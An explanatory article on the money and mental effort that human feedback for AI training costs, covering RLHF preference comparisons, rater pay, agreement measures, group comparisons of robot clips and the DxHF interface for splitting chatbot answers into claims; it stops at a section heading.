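# Reducing the economic and cognitive cost of human feedback for safety-critical AI training

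## What human feedback is and what it costs

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give about an AI system's output or behaviour so that developers can train or test the system. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark an answer as harmful, or take the wheel from a car that is learning to drive. People who make such judgements are called raters. Developers use raters when they cannot write down in advance what they want. For example, no existing program reliably checks whether medical advice would mislead a reader.

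Much human feedback concerns ordinary helpfulness, such as whether an answer is clear and to the point. Feedback becomes safety-critical when raters judge whether output is harmful or false, or when people supervise machines that can hurt someone, such as cars and robots. A late reaction while supervising a car can cause a crash within seconds. Mistakes in rating text cause harm more slowly, because when raters approve of confident falsehoods, training makes such falsehoods more common.

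### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons, or judgements of which of two outputs is better, and fit a reward model to them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

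Raters never see most of the answers scored in that last step. The reward model extrapolates from the raters' comparisons, so a consistent mistake in those comparisons carries over to the unchecked answers.

A comparison is easier to use than a rating out of five, because two raters can mean different things by a four and still agree on which answer is better. But comparisons are only relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative. If both answers contain dangerous instructions, the rater can pick the milder one, and the comparison alone doesn't record that both were unacceptable.

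The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Give each answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), using natural logarithms. If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises that answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

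Lambert's version has no term for the rater. Researchers who want one multiply the difference by a rationality parameter, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with β = 0 chooses between two answers at random. When the answers are one point apart, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Calling β "rationality" is slightly unfair, because a low β can come from a confusing screen or a subject the rater never studied. The same person may have a high β for spelling and a low one for tax law.

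Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the scores, because doubling β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Measuring how good a rater is in absolute terms therefore requires some items with known answers. The model also assumes that most errors occur on close calls, where they do little harm, which is doubtful for safety work. Raters may choose a fluent, well-organised falsehood over an honest answer even when the falsehood is far worse.

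*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a formalism by Jeon and colleagues that treats corrections and demonstrations, like comparisons, as a person's choice from a set of options. Under this formalism, a driver who grabs the wheel has chosen to intervene rather than let the car continue.

### Money and mental effort

The economic cost of a label depends on raters' pay, the time each judgement takes, and the number of raters who judge each item. Training the raters and checking their work add to the cost. Some labels are also discarded. Lambert sketches a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches because both sides are still settling what they want. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never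 reaches a final model. For 2026, Lambert estimates that one human preference comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI model's judgement costs less than a cent.

The price buyers pay for feedback leaves out costs that raters bear. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers time spent waiting for work and unpaid training as well as low wages.

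The cognitive cost is the mental demand the work places on the rater. Comparing two long answers means reading both and remembering the first while reading the second. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, gives the example of two versions of a computer program, where the rater has to follow the code and perhaps run it before forming an opinion. Someone supervising a car must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Violent or abusive material adds distress. Metz and colleagues include the rater's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback, which makes sense because the same judgment may be less reliable at the end of a shift.

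Invoices and time logs measure the economic cost reasonably well. The standard measure of cognitive load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance, where a higher number means a worse performance. In the full version, they also compare the factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The score is the average of the six ratings, each weighted by the number of times they chose that factor. Many studies skip the comparisons and use the unweighted average, known as "raw TLX".

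The questionnaire records how the work felt to raters afterwards, which is not quite the same as how hard it was. Researchers therefore also measure time per item, errors and behaviour, such as how often a rater goes back to reread. Any of these measures can mislead on its own. For example, a rater who has stopped reading will be quick and may report a low workload.

### What AI developers pay

Advertised pay for raters varies widely. Recruiters were offering $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, covers a broader set of offers. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among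 roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 at the best-paying platform and $24 at the worst. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work a person actually gets, so they don't establish what raters earn.

Payments by Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers, give a better idea of what people receive. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor says it pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. That averages a little over $130 per person per day, for an unknown number of hours. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives Mercor's revenue as $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% coming from developers of foundation models and about two-thirds going to contractors.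 Revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, which is fairly close to the figure in The Star.

Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that AI-training revenue at Handshake, a large competitor of Mercor, had reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which relays reporting by Forbes.

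*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) reports that there are no good statistics for the industry as a whole. It cites rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies.

Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power for training leading models. But the computing figure covers only the final training runs of released models, not the earlier experiments, and the labelling figure is the big labelling firms' revenue from all customers. Both choices raise the ratio. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, use a broader measure and reach the opposite conclusion. They cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's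 research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. So the whole industry's human data in 2025 may have cost about as much as one company's research computing.

All these totals cover far more than preference comparisons. Barber and Denain describe a fast-growing trade in training environments, with single tasks priced at $200 to $2,000. These environments are simulated workplaces where an automatic grader scores the model. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. It is unknown how much of the money goes to safety judgements.

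### Measuring the quality of feedback

A cheaper label is a saving only if it is about as good as the expensive one. The most direct way to check is to measure accuracy against a reference label, the answer researchers treat as correct because an expert panel settled it or because they built it into the item. Often no reference label exists, so researchers fall back on agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement.

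Raw agreement can flatter raters badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take an invented case in which two raters sort 100 chatbot answers.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, and each called 15 answers harmful and 85 harmless. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on "harmful" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and on "harmless" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, or 74.5% in all. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

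If Rater 2 instead called every answer harmless without reading it, the two raters would still agree on 85 answers, but kappa would be exactly 0. With Rater 1's judgements as the reference labels, Rater 2 would be 85% accurate despite missing every harmful answer. For safety work, it helps to count separately how many harmful items a rater missed and how many harmless ones the rater flagged.

Kappa also can't detect errors that raters share, since two people fooled by the same falsehood will agree. Disagreement isn't always a mistake, either. Lambert lists it as an open question whether differences between raters are noise or information about what different people want. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and settled on seven measures of feedback quality, some of which concern the interface and the learning system rather than the rater. For example, a rater may have a sound opinion that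 the interface gives them no way to express.

### What a label is worth

A costing with invented numbers shows how price and accuracy interact. A rater earns $15 an hour and makes 20 judgements an hour, so each label costs $0.75 in pay. (If a vendor passes on two-thirds of its revenue, as Mercor does, the buyer pays about $1.13.) The rater is right 75% of the time. To do better, the developer can ask three raters and take the majority. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

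0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

So accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, and the price triples to $2.25.

Whether that is a good deal depends on what the label is for. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a perfect label carries one bit and a coin toss carries none. A label with accuracy p carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

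| What the developer buys | Pay | Bits | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, 75% accurate | $0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Majority of three on one item | $2.25 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Three single labels on three different items | $2.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| One label, 90% accurate, at the same pay and speed | $0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

A reward model can average over many errors, so for training one it is better to have three raters label three different items than the same item. For a test set, or a decision to block a particular answer, each individual label has to be right, and a majority vote may be worth the money. Keeping the vote count also helps, because with these raters a unanimous verdict is right 96% of the time, while a two-to-one verdict is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single rater.

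The last row is the most relevant to interface designers. A label that is 90% accurate carries 2.8 times as much information as one that is 75% accurate, so it would still be worth buying at $2.11, or if it took the rater just over eight minutes instead of three. In the Bradley–Terry model, raising accuracy on a given pair from 75% to 90% is equivalent to doubling β.

This arithmetic assumes that raters err independently and mistake A for B as often as B for A. Neither assumption holds reliably. Lambert lists several biases in preference data, including a preference for longer answers and an outsized influence of an answer's opening words. If three raters share a bias, their majority repeats it, and in the worst case the developer pays $2.25 for a label that is still 75% accurate. In safety work, errors are probably also lopsided, because overlooking a well-hidden problem is easier than inventing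 one. Measuring feedback in bits also leaves out the consequences of errors, so missing a working recipe for a poison counts the same as misjudging a poem.

### Where the cost can fall

Shi argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has treated the rater's interface as an implementation detail. Shi proposes a five-stage model of the path from AI system to rater and back: sampling the data, transforming it into something visible, displaying it interactively, letting the rater analyse it, and recording the feedback. Shi supports the model with two case studies and a comparison of six interfaces rather than a new experiment on raters, so it can help identify where savings might lie but doesn't show how large they are. Combining the second and third stages leaves four places to look for savings.

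The choice of items comes first. Shi's criterion is that the sample should yield as much information as possible. If a reward model assigns a well-calibrated 95% probability that a reliable rater would prefer one of two answers, even a perfect label adds only 0.29 bits on average. The same three minutes would yield more information on a pair where the model's probability is close to 50%.

Many interfaces display two texts side by side and give the rater no other help. Shi suggests that another AI model could summarise long outputs or mark possible problems. This may spare a lot of reading, but every rater would see the same summary, so their judgments would lose the independence that makes a majority vote useful. If the summary omits the dangerous sentence, all of them are likely to miss it.

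During exploration, the rater makes comparisons, opens details and checks suspicions before answering. This tends to add time, so the rater produces fewer labels per hour. By the costing above, a few extra minutes can still be worth the expense if they raise accuracy enough.

Asking raters to rank several answers at once reduces the work needed for each comparison. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt instead of comparing two. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, though the rater reads each answer only once or a few times. The 36 comparisons provide less information than 36 separate judgements because they all come from one person's view of one prompt, and OpenAI grouped them in training to keep the model from overfitting to them. Some of the detail raters provide can also go unused.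 Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work asked raters for a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a choice of one answer or the other before training the reward model.

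## Comparing groups of robot behaviours instead of pairs

Ranking several chatbot answers at once saves raters some rereading. Grouping robot clips could save more work, because a person can look over a dozen short clips and quickly see that most show the same fall. One decision covering all the similar clips can replace many preference comparisons. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated robots learning to hop, run or reach, so the evidence concerns ordinary performance rather than safety.

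### Pairs of short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a high score, called the reward. The score came from a reward model fitted to preference comparisons. For each comparison, a rater watched two clips of one to two seconds each and pressed a key for left, right, "tie" or "can't tell".

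Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight simple tasks, such as hopping or running to the right, 700 comparisons (35 to 58 minutes of work) trained the robots to perform nearly as well as they do when trained on the true reward. For Atari games, the contractors made 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, though they gave that feedback themselves.

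"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. So human feedback was already cheap for tasks that anyone can judge. A faster method matters more when the raters are doctors or engineers, whose time costs more.

The rater also had to stay available throughout training. When all the comparisons came at the start, some programs playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

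### Sorting behaviours into groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which the rater compares two groups of clips at a time. The interface works best with fewer than 200 behaviours per round.

The software represents each behaviour as a series of joint angles and positions, often 20 or more numbers for each moment. It first aligns these series in time using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two recordings until their similar moments line up, then measures the remaining difference. Two robots that topple in the same way half a second apart therefore count as near neighbours.

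The next step is hierarchical clustering, which starts with each behaviour in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until a single tree contains them all. Low branches hold a few nearly identical behaviours, while high branches hold large, loose groups. Kompatscher and colleagues compared this method with two common ways of flattening such data onto a map. In ten test cases, behaviours in the tree's groups had more similar true rewards. This matters because judging a group as a whole only makes sense if its members deserve the same judgement.

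The rater sees the tree as a ring-shaped chart. The inner segments are single behaviours, and those further out are the groups that contain them. Clicking a segment loads its clips into a second panel, where the rater can remove a stray clip or move it to the other group before choosing the better group. Coloured lines across the ring mark comparisons the rater has already made, and grey lines mark suggested ones.

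The suggestions come from three reward models that start from different random settings. For any two groups, the software calculates

score = disagreement between groups / (r × disagreement within groups)

Disagreement here means how much the three models' predictions vary, and r is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's. The score is high when the models disagree about which group is better but largely agree about the clips inside each group, and the two groups are similar in size.

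The last step turns the rater's choice into training data. If the rater prefers a group of three clips to a group of four, there are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a clip from one group with a clip from the other. Kompatscher and colleagues first tried using all such pairs, but the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. They then chose to use only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, here four, with every clip appearing at least once.

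With this interface they taught a robot to stand up using 601 pairs in about 35 minutes (about 17 a minute), another to do the splits using 616 pairs in 40 minutes (about 15 a minute), and a third to do a double backflip using 1,032 pairs in 34 minutes (about 30 a minute). The contractors in 2017 compared 12 to 20 pairs a minute, one pair at a time, so only the double backflip was clearly faster. The tasks differ, though, so a controlled comparison is more informative.

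### The simulated raters

Kompatscher and colleagues ran two evaluations. The first used programs instead of people as raters, and each program judged by the true reward plus random noise. There were six tasks: three with running or hopping robots, one with a reaching arm, one with a car driving to a finish line, and one with an agent moving to a goal on a simple grid. They did five training runs for each combination of task and rater.

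An algorithm chose single pairs of behaviours for one simulated rater to judge, and groups of up to eight for another. The third rater was meant to imitate a person exploring the chart. It looked up the true rewards, which no real rater can do, and used them to choose its own groups covering the range from bad behaviour to good.

| Simulated rater | Training pairs (average) | Final reward compared with single pairs | Final reward with the number of pairs capped |
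|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by the algorithm | 1,209 | +41.3% | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen using true rewards | 690 | +69.34% | 0.92 |

The main result, the 69.34% in the last row, is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the 41.3% is not. Both percentages are based on rescaled rewards. The tasks score on very different scales, so Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the final rewards until the middle half of the runs spanned one unit. The 69.34% is apparently a gap of 0.69 of these units rather than a ratio, because it is exactly the sum of the 41.3% and the third rater's reported 28.04% lead over the second, and ratios don't add up that way. In raw reward, the gain ranged from about 1% on the car and grid tasks to more than sixfold on one of the walking robots.

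The right-hand column comes from an extra analysis that limited every rater to the same number of pairs. The groups chosen by the algorithm now did significantly worse than single pairs. The groups chosen using true rewards still did best, but their lead over single pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.078). Kompatscher and colleagues call the limit unrealistic, since the purpose of judging groups is to collect more pairs. But the analysis does show that a pair derived from a group judgement can be less useful than a pair judged on its own.

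### The ten experts

The second evaluation used ten human experts with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning. Each trained the hopping robot with both interfaces, in an order that varied between participants. After half an hour of practice, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each interface. The robot retrained for about two minutes after each round.

In the same time, the experts produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface than with single pairs, and nine of the ten produced more. According to the true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those from single pairs. These error rates correspond to 0.51 and 0.45 bits of information per label. If every pair were a separate judgement, the group interface would have delivered about 2.1 times as much information in the 21 minutes.

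Robots trained with groups had an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, a gain of 60.9%. Seven of the ten experts got the better robot from the group interface. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference is statistically significant, because so few people took part. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an announcement by FCAI, the Finnish research centre behind the study, leads with the 60% and mentions the small number of test subjects further down.

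As instructed, the experts followed the software's suggestions about two-thirds of the time and chose their own comparisons for the rest. In the simulation, it was the self-chosen comparisons that remained effective when the number of pairs was capped. So the study doesn't establish how well people do when they choose every comparison themselves.

The gain in speed came with more mental effort. On five-point scales, the experts rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful but harder to use. The study did not use NASA-TLX or any other workload questionnaire, so the size of the extra load is unknown. The expert who trained the study's best robot said the group interface was "more cognitively demanding". Someone who rates clips for 21 minutes may accept the extra effort more readily than someone who does it all day.

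### What one group judgement is worth

Counting preferences makes the group interface look more informative than it is, because a single click produces several preferences. In the earlier example with groups of three and four clips, suppose the rater is right 90% of the time, whether judging pairs or groups. Four separate comparisons contain 0.4 errors on average, and if the errors are independent, all four are wrong only once in 10,000 times. If the clips within each group deserve the same verdict, four pairs derived from a single group judgement also contain 0.4 errors on average, but they are either all right or all wrong, so all four are wrong one time in ten. The four separate comparisons provide 2.1 bits of information, while the group judgement provides 0.53 bits, whether the software turns it into four pairs or twelve.

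Mixed groups create a different problem. Suppose the rater correctly prefers the group of three on the whole, but one of its clips is worse than everything in the other group. If the software uses all 12 pairs, four are labelled wrongly. If it samples four pairs, the bad clip appears in one or two, and those are labelled wrongly. On average, a third of the labels are wrong either way. Sampling fewer pairs limits the weight of a mistaken grouping but doesn't make the labels more accurate. Extra pairs therefore add less as groups become purer, and more of them are wrong as groups become more mixed.

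This arithmetic slightly understates the value of group judgements. The reward model has to learn what the four clips have in common, and several examples may help it do so. Small slips in perception also tend to cancel out across a group, which is how Kompatscher and colleagues explain the lower error rate. This doesn't correct a misunderstanding that applies to the whole group. For instance, the clustering uses the robot's joint angles and positions, so two clips could land in the same group even if a person stood in the robot's path in only one of them. A rater who skimmed the group might approve both.

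InstructGPT offers direct evidence that pairs from one sitting overlap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a reward model overfitted after a single pass through the shuffled pairs, so OpenAI grouped the pairs from each ranking. Lambert adds that averaging each prompt's pairs into one update stops prompts with more answers from dominating training. A similar approach would presumably work for group judgements of robots.

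*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) found a similar result with an AI model as the rater. GPT-5.6 Luna judged images of a simulated robot arm, answering four queries per round of training. Comparing two images per query gave four pairs a round, while ranking five images gave 40. The arm learned to open a drawer equally well with either method, succeeding 89% of the time. Rankings did somewhat better at closing a door (47% against 39%) and much worse at pressing a button (7% against 38%). These differences are noisy, with only five runs per condition, but ten times as many pairs brought no consistent gain. The experiment also tested training on each ranking as a whole, using the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. After correction for multiple tests, the results did not differ significantly from those of splitting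 the ranking into pairs.

The best case for using every possible pair comes from an earlier system. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022), raters circled clusters of similar still images on a map and ranked the clusters. Zhang and colleagues expected many of the resulting pairs to be similar and not very informative, but the method still saved a lot of time. It matched the best result from comparing pairs in 1,330 seconds of rating instead of 3,345 on one task, and in 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489 on another. The raters in these tests were simulated, but a real person did about as well on the two tasks where Zhang and colleagues checked.

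However, the competing method compared single still images. Christiano and colleagues had found that stills require significantly more comparisons than short clips to get the same result. The sevenfold saving on the second task would therefore probably have been smaller if the competing method had used clips.

### Asking for more than a choice

Another way to get more information from each judgement is to ask the rater for more detail. The rater then supplies the extra information directly, instead of it being derived from a single answer, but this takes effort.

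In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) had raters choose the better of two clips and mark which moments mattered to their choice. The training method calculates how strongly the reward model's output depends on each moment and penalises the model when the moments it depends on most differ from those the rater marked. A second penalty pushes the model to rely on only a few moments.

The rater was simulated, and it took its explanations from a program that had already learned the task. With 700 comparisons and no rating errors, the marks clearly sped up learning for only one of three simulated robots. When Karalus added various kinds of human-like error, the marks helped in quite a few cases and didn't slow learning down. The robots eventually reached the same level with or without the marks, so the marks can only reduce the rater's work by reducing the number of comparisons needed to get there.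 Each clip could have up to 50 steps, so a rater might have to consider 100 steps per comparison. Karalus acknowledges the extra mental effort but doesn't measure it. If marking the moments doubles the time per comparison, the method has to halve the number of comparisons to keep the total time the same.

Spoken or written remarks may be easier to give than pairwise comparisons. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen, including how fast it should move and how close it should come. The task was relevant to safety, but participants watched videos rather than sharing the room with the robot. A full set of pairs could have required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds, and the work caused severe fatigue. Commenting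 in their own words took about six minutes and scored better than pairs on every part of the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire.

A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the participants wanted. Shankar and colleagues didn't test whether the robot behaved better under these rules than under rules learned from pairs. An ordinary questionnaire was faster still, at about four minutes, but someone has to write a new one for each task.

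The most direct comparison of effort and benefit concerns video recognition. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026), Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues had 149 people check AI-written descriptions of short videos, such as "Person carries bags of books up the stairs". Half the descriptions contained errors. The videos showed everyday activities, with no safety element. Each person had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips using one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing them, or rewriting the description freely.

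Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by marking. Replacing words and free rewriting were the slowest, with no significant difference between them overall. Free rewriting had the highest quality score, based on how many parts of a description the person handled correctly. But in the last quarter of the session, people wrote faster and the score for free rewriting fell below those for marking and replacing. Correct additions counted towards the score, which somewhat favoured the two slower methods because only they allowed additions.

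Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two video models to decide whether a description was accurate.

| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Marking wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | 84% | 68% |
| Free rewriting | 90% | 75% |

By these figures, yes/no answers give most of the benefit for the least time, and marking words takes longer without improving on them. But the experiment used only 80 clips for training and 10 for testing. The prompt also included the person's feedback, so it could state that the user had answered "no" just before asking the model whether the description was accurate. The accuracy therefore partly measures how well a model uses a correction it was given, and is weaker evidence of how well it would judge a new video without one.

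Shahriari and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of free rewriting from shorter feedback by having a language model expand it into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had replaced the wrong words. When they had only answered yes or no, the language model had to guess what was wrong with the description, and accuracy fell from 65% to 26%.

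## Breaking long answers into single claims

A rater can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over, but has to read two long chatbot answers to know which is better. Shi describes the group interface for robot clips as a way to collect feedback more efficiently, and DxHF, an interface for written answers, as a way to improve the quality of feedback.

In an ordinary side-by-side comparison, according to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the rater reads the conversation and both answers, works out which passages deal with the same point, decides which answer handles each point better, and combines those preferences into one choice. The rater does most of this mentally, and anything in the first answer that they have forgotten by the end of the second is left out of the comparison.

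Comparing long answers can also take a long time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed raters choosing between long answers to difficult questions about a document. An ordinary choice took 419 seconds (about seven minutes), and the four raters still agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

### What raters do while they read

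de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 crowd workers read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three workers judging each pair. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset. All the text was blurred except where the worker pointed the mouse, so the cursor's path showed roughly what the worker was reading. The two answers together averaged 272 words.

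In 54% of trials, the worker went back to a section after leaving it. Workers most often returned to the answer they went on to choose, apparently as a final check. They often decided before they had finished reading. They mostly skipped words near the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected. Because they skipped endings in the chosen answer too, training could reinforce an answer with a dangerous last sentence that the worker never read.

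Re-reading was more common among workers who agreed with each other, but going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A rater who returns once may be checking, but one who returns several times probably can't decide. The workers who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315), though both groups read almost the same share of the words. These are only correlations, and an easy pair could produce both a short reading path and agreement, so telling raters to re-read might achieve nothing. Reading blurred text through a moving gap is also slower than normal reading, and some workers complained about this.

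Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers without blurring the text, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. On average, workers again focused mostly on the early part of an answer, though some read steadily to the end and others barely read at all. Workers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on a slightly later part of the left-hand one.

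These reading traces contain some information about what people prefer. Standard reward models that used only the text correctly predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, and a model that also used the traces reached 64%. The 64% is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues used all the data to select the most useful features before testing.

### From two texts to two lists

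DxHF relies on decomposition, which means dividing an answer into parts that a person can judge separately. The parts are claims, which are short sentences that each make one point.

Suppose someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. Answer A reads, "Open a window and scrub the tiles with diluted bleach." Answer B reads, "Scrub the tiles with bleach and add vinegar for extra strength. My grandmother swore by it."

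Ordinary software first cuts each answer into sentences. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then splits each sentence into claims, under instructions to use only words from the original. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Finally, the software links claims from the two answers that have similar meanings, and GPT-4o supplies a keyword for each link. The result might look like this, with made-up relevance scores in brackets:

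| Answer A | Keyword | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window (0.5) | | |
| Scrub the tiles with diluted bleach (0.9) | bleach | Scrub the tiles with bleach (0.9) |
| | | Add vinegar for extra strength (0.6) |
| | | My grandmother swore by it (0.1) |

The rater starts from the ordinary screen with two answers and presses a button to open the lists of claims. The full answers move to the sides and stay visible. Pointing at a claim highlights the claims linked to it and the passage it came from. The rater can also sort the claims by relevance, or close the lists to return to the plain answers.

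In the example, the vinegar claim has no link, so the rater can quickly see that only answer B suggests it. But mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, and splitting the answer puts them in separate claims that each look like ordinary cleaning advice. A rater who knows about the gas will probably still notice the danger, but for one who doesn't, the interface makes the two answers easier to compare without making the danger any clearer.

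### Three evaluations

Shi and colleagues first tested decomposition on simulated raters, using 50 pairs of answers from the same Anthropic dataset. Each answer had at least five sentences, and the answers in each pair were similar in length. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either the whole answers or their separate claims. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into choices at different values of β, the rationality parameter.

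Decomposition with both ranking and linking was the most accurate strategy at every β. When β was below 2, even plain decomposition was more accurate than scoring the whole text. When β was above 3, the benefit of decomposition levelled off, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the simulated raters giving every claim equal weight.

The advantage at low β may partly come from the size of the scores. The paper calls a decomposed answer's score an average, but the formulas add up the claims' scores without dividing. Suppose each answer has ten claims, and each claim in answer A scores 0.1 higher than each claim in answer B. Averaging the scores gives a difference of 0.1 between the answers, so a rater with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time. Adding them gives a difference of 1, so the same rater picks A 73% of the time. Adding therefore has the same effect as raising β tenfold, and the simulated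 rater would look more careful even though it judged the claims no better.

The second evaluation avoids this problem because the raters were people. Each of 160 crowd workers made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface, choosing the more helpful answer each time. Accuracy, measured against the dataset's labels, was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). The study used only ten pairs of answers, so it gives better evidence about variation across people than across texts. Shi and colleagues excluded workers who took less than ten seconds per response, so the result may not apply to raters who rush.

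Among the 138 workers who had not given the highest certainty rating, the gain rose to 6.4 points (p = 0.006). If the other 22 account for the difference between the two gains, they did about six points worse with DxHF, but 22 people are too few to establish that. This would fit the workers' comments, since many liked DxHF for complicated questions but some found the extra information distracting when the choice was simple.

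In the third evaluation, 36 new participants each made three comparisons with the full interface, three without the links and three without the relevance shading. They rated the full version most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without links and 63.0% without shading. Each version received 108 judgements, so the difference between the full version and the one without links is a single judgement. The evaluation therefore shows that people found the links useful, but not that the links helped them choose correctly.

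### Eighteen extra seconds

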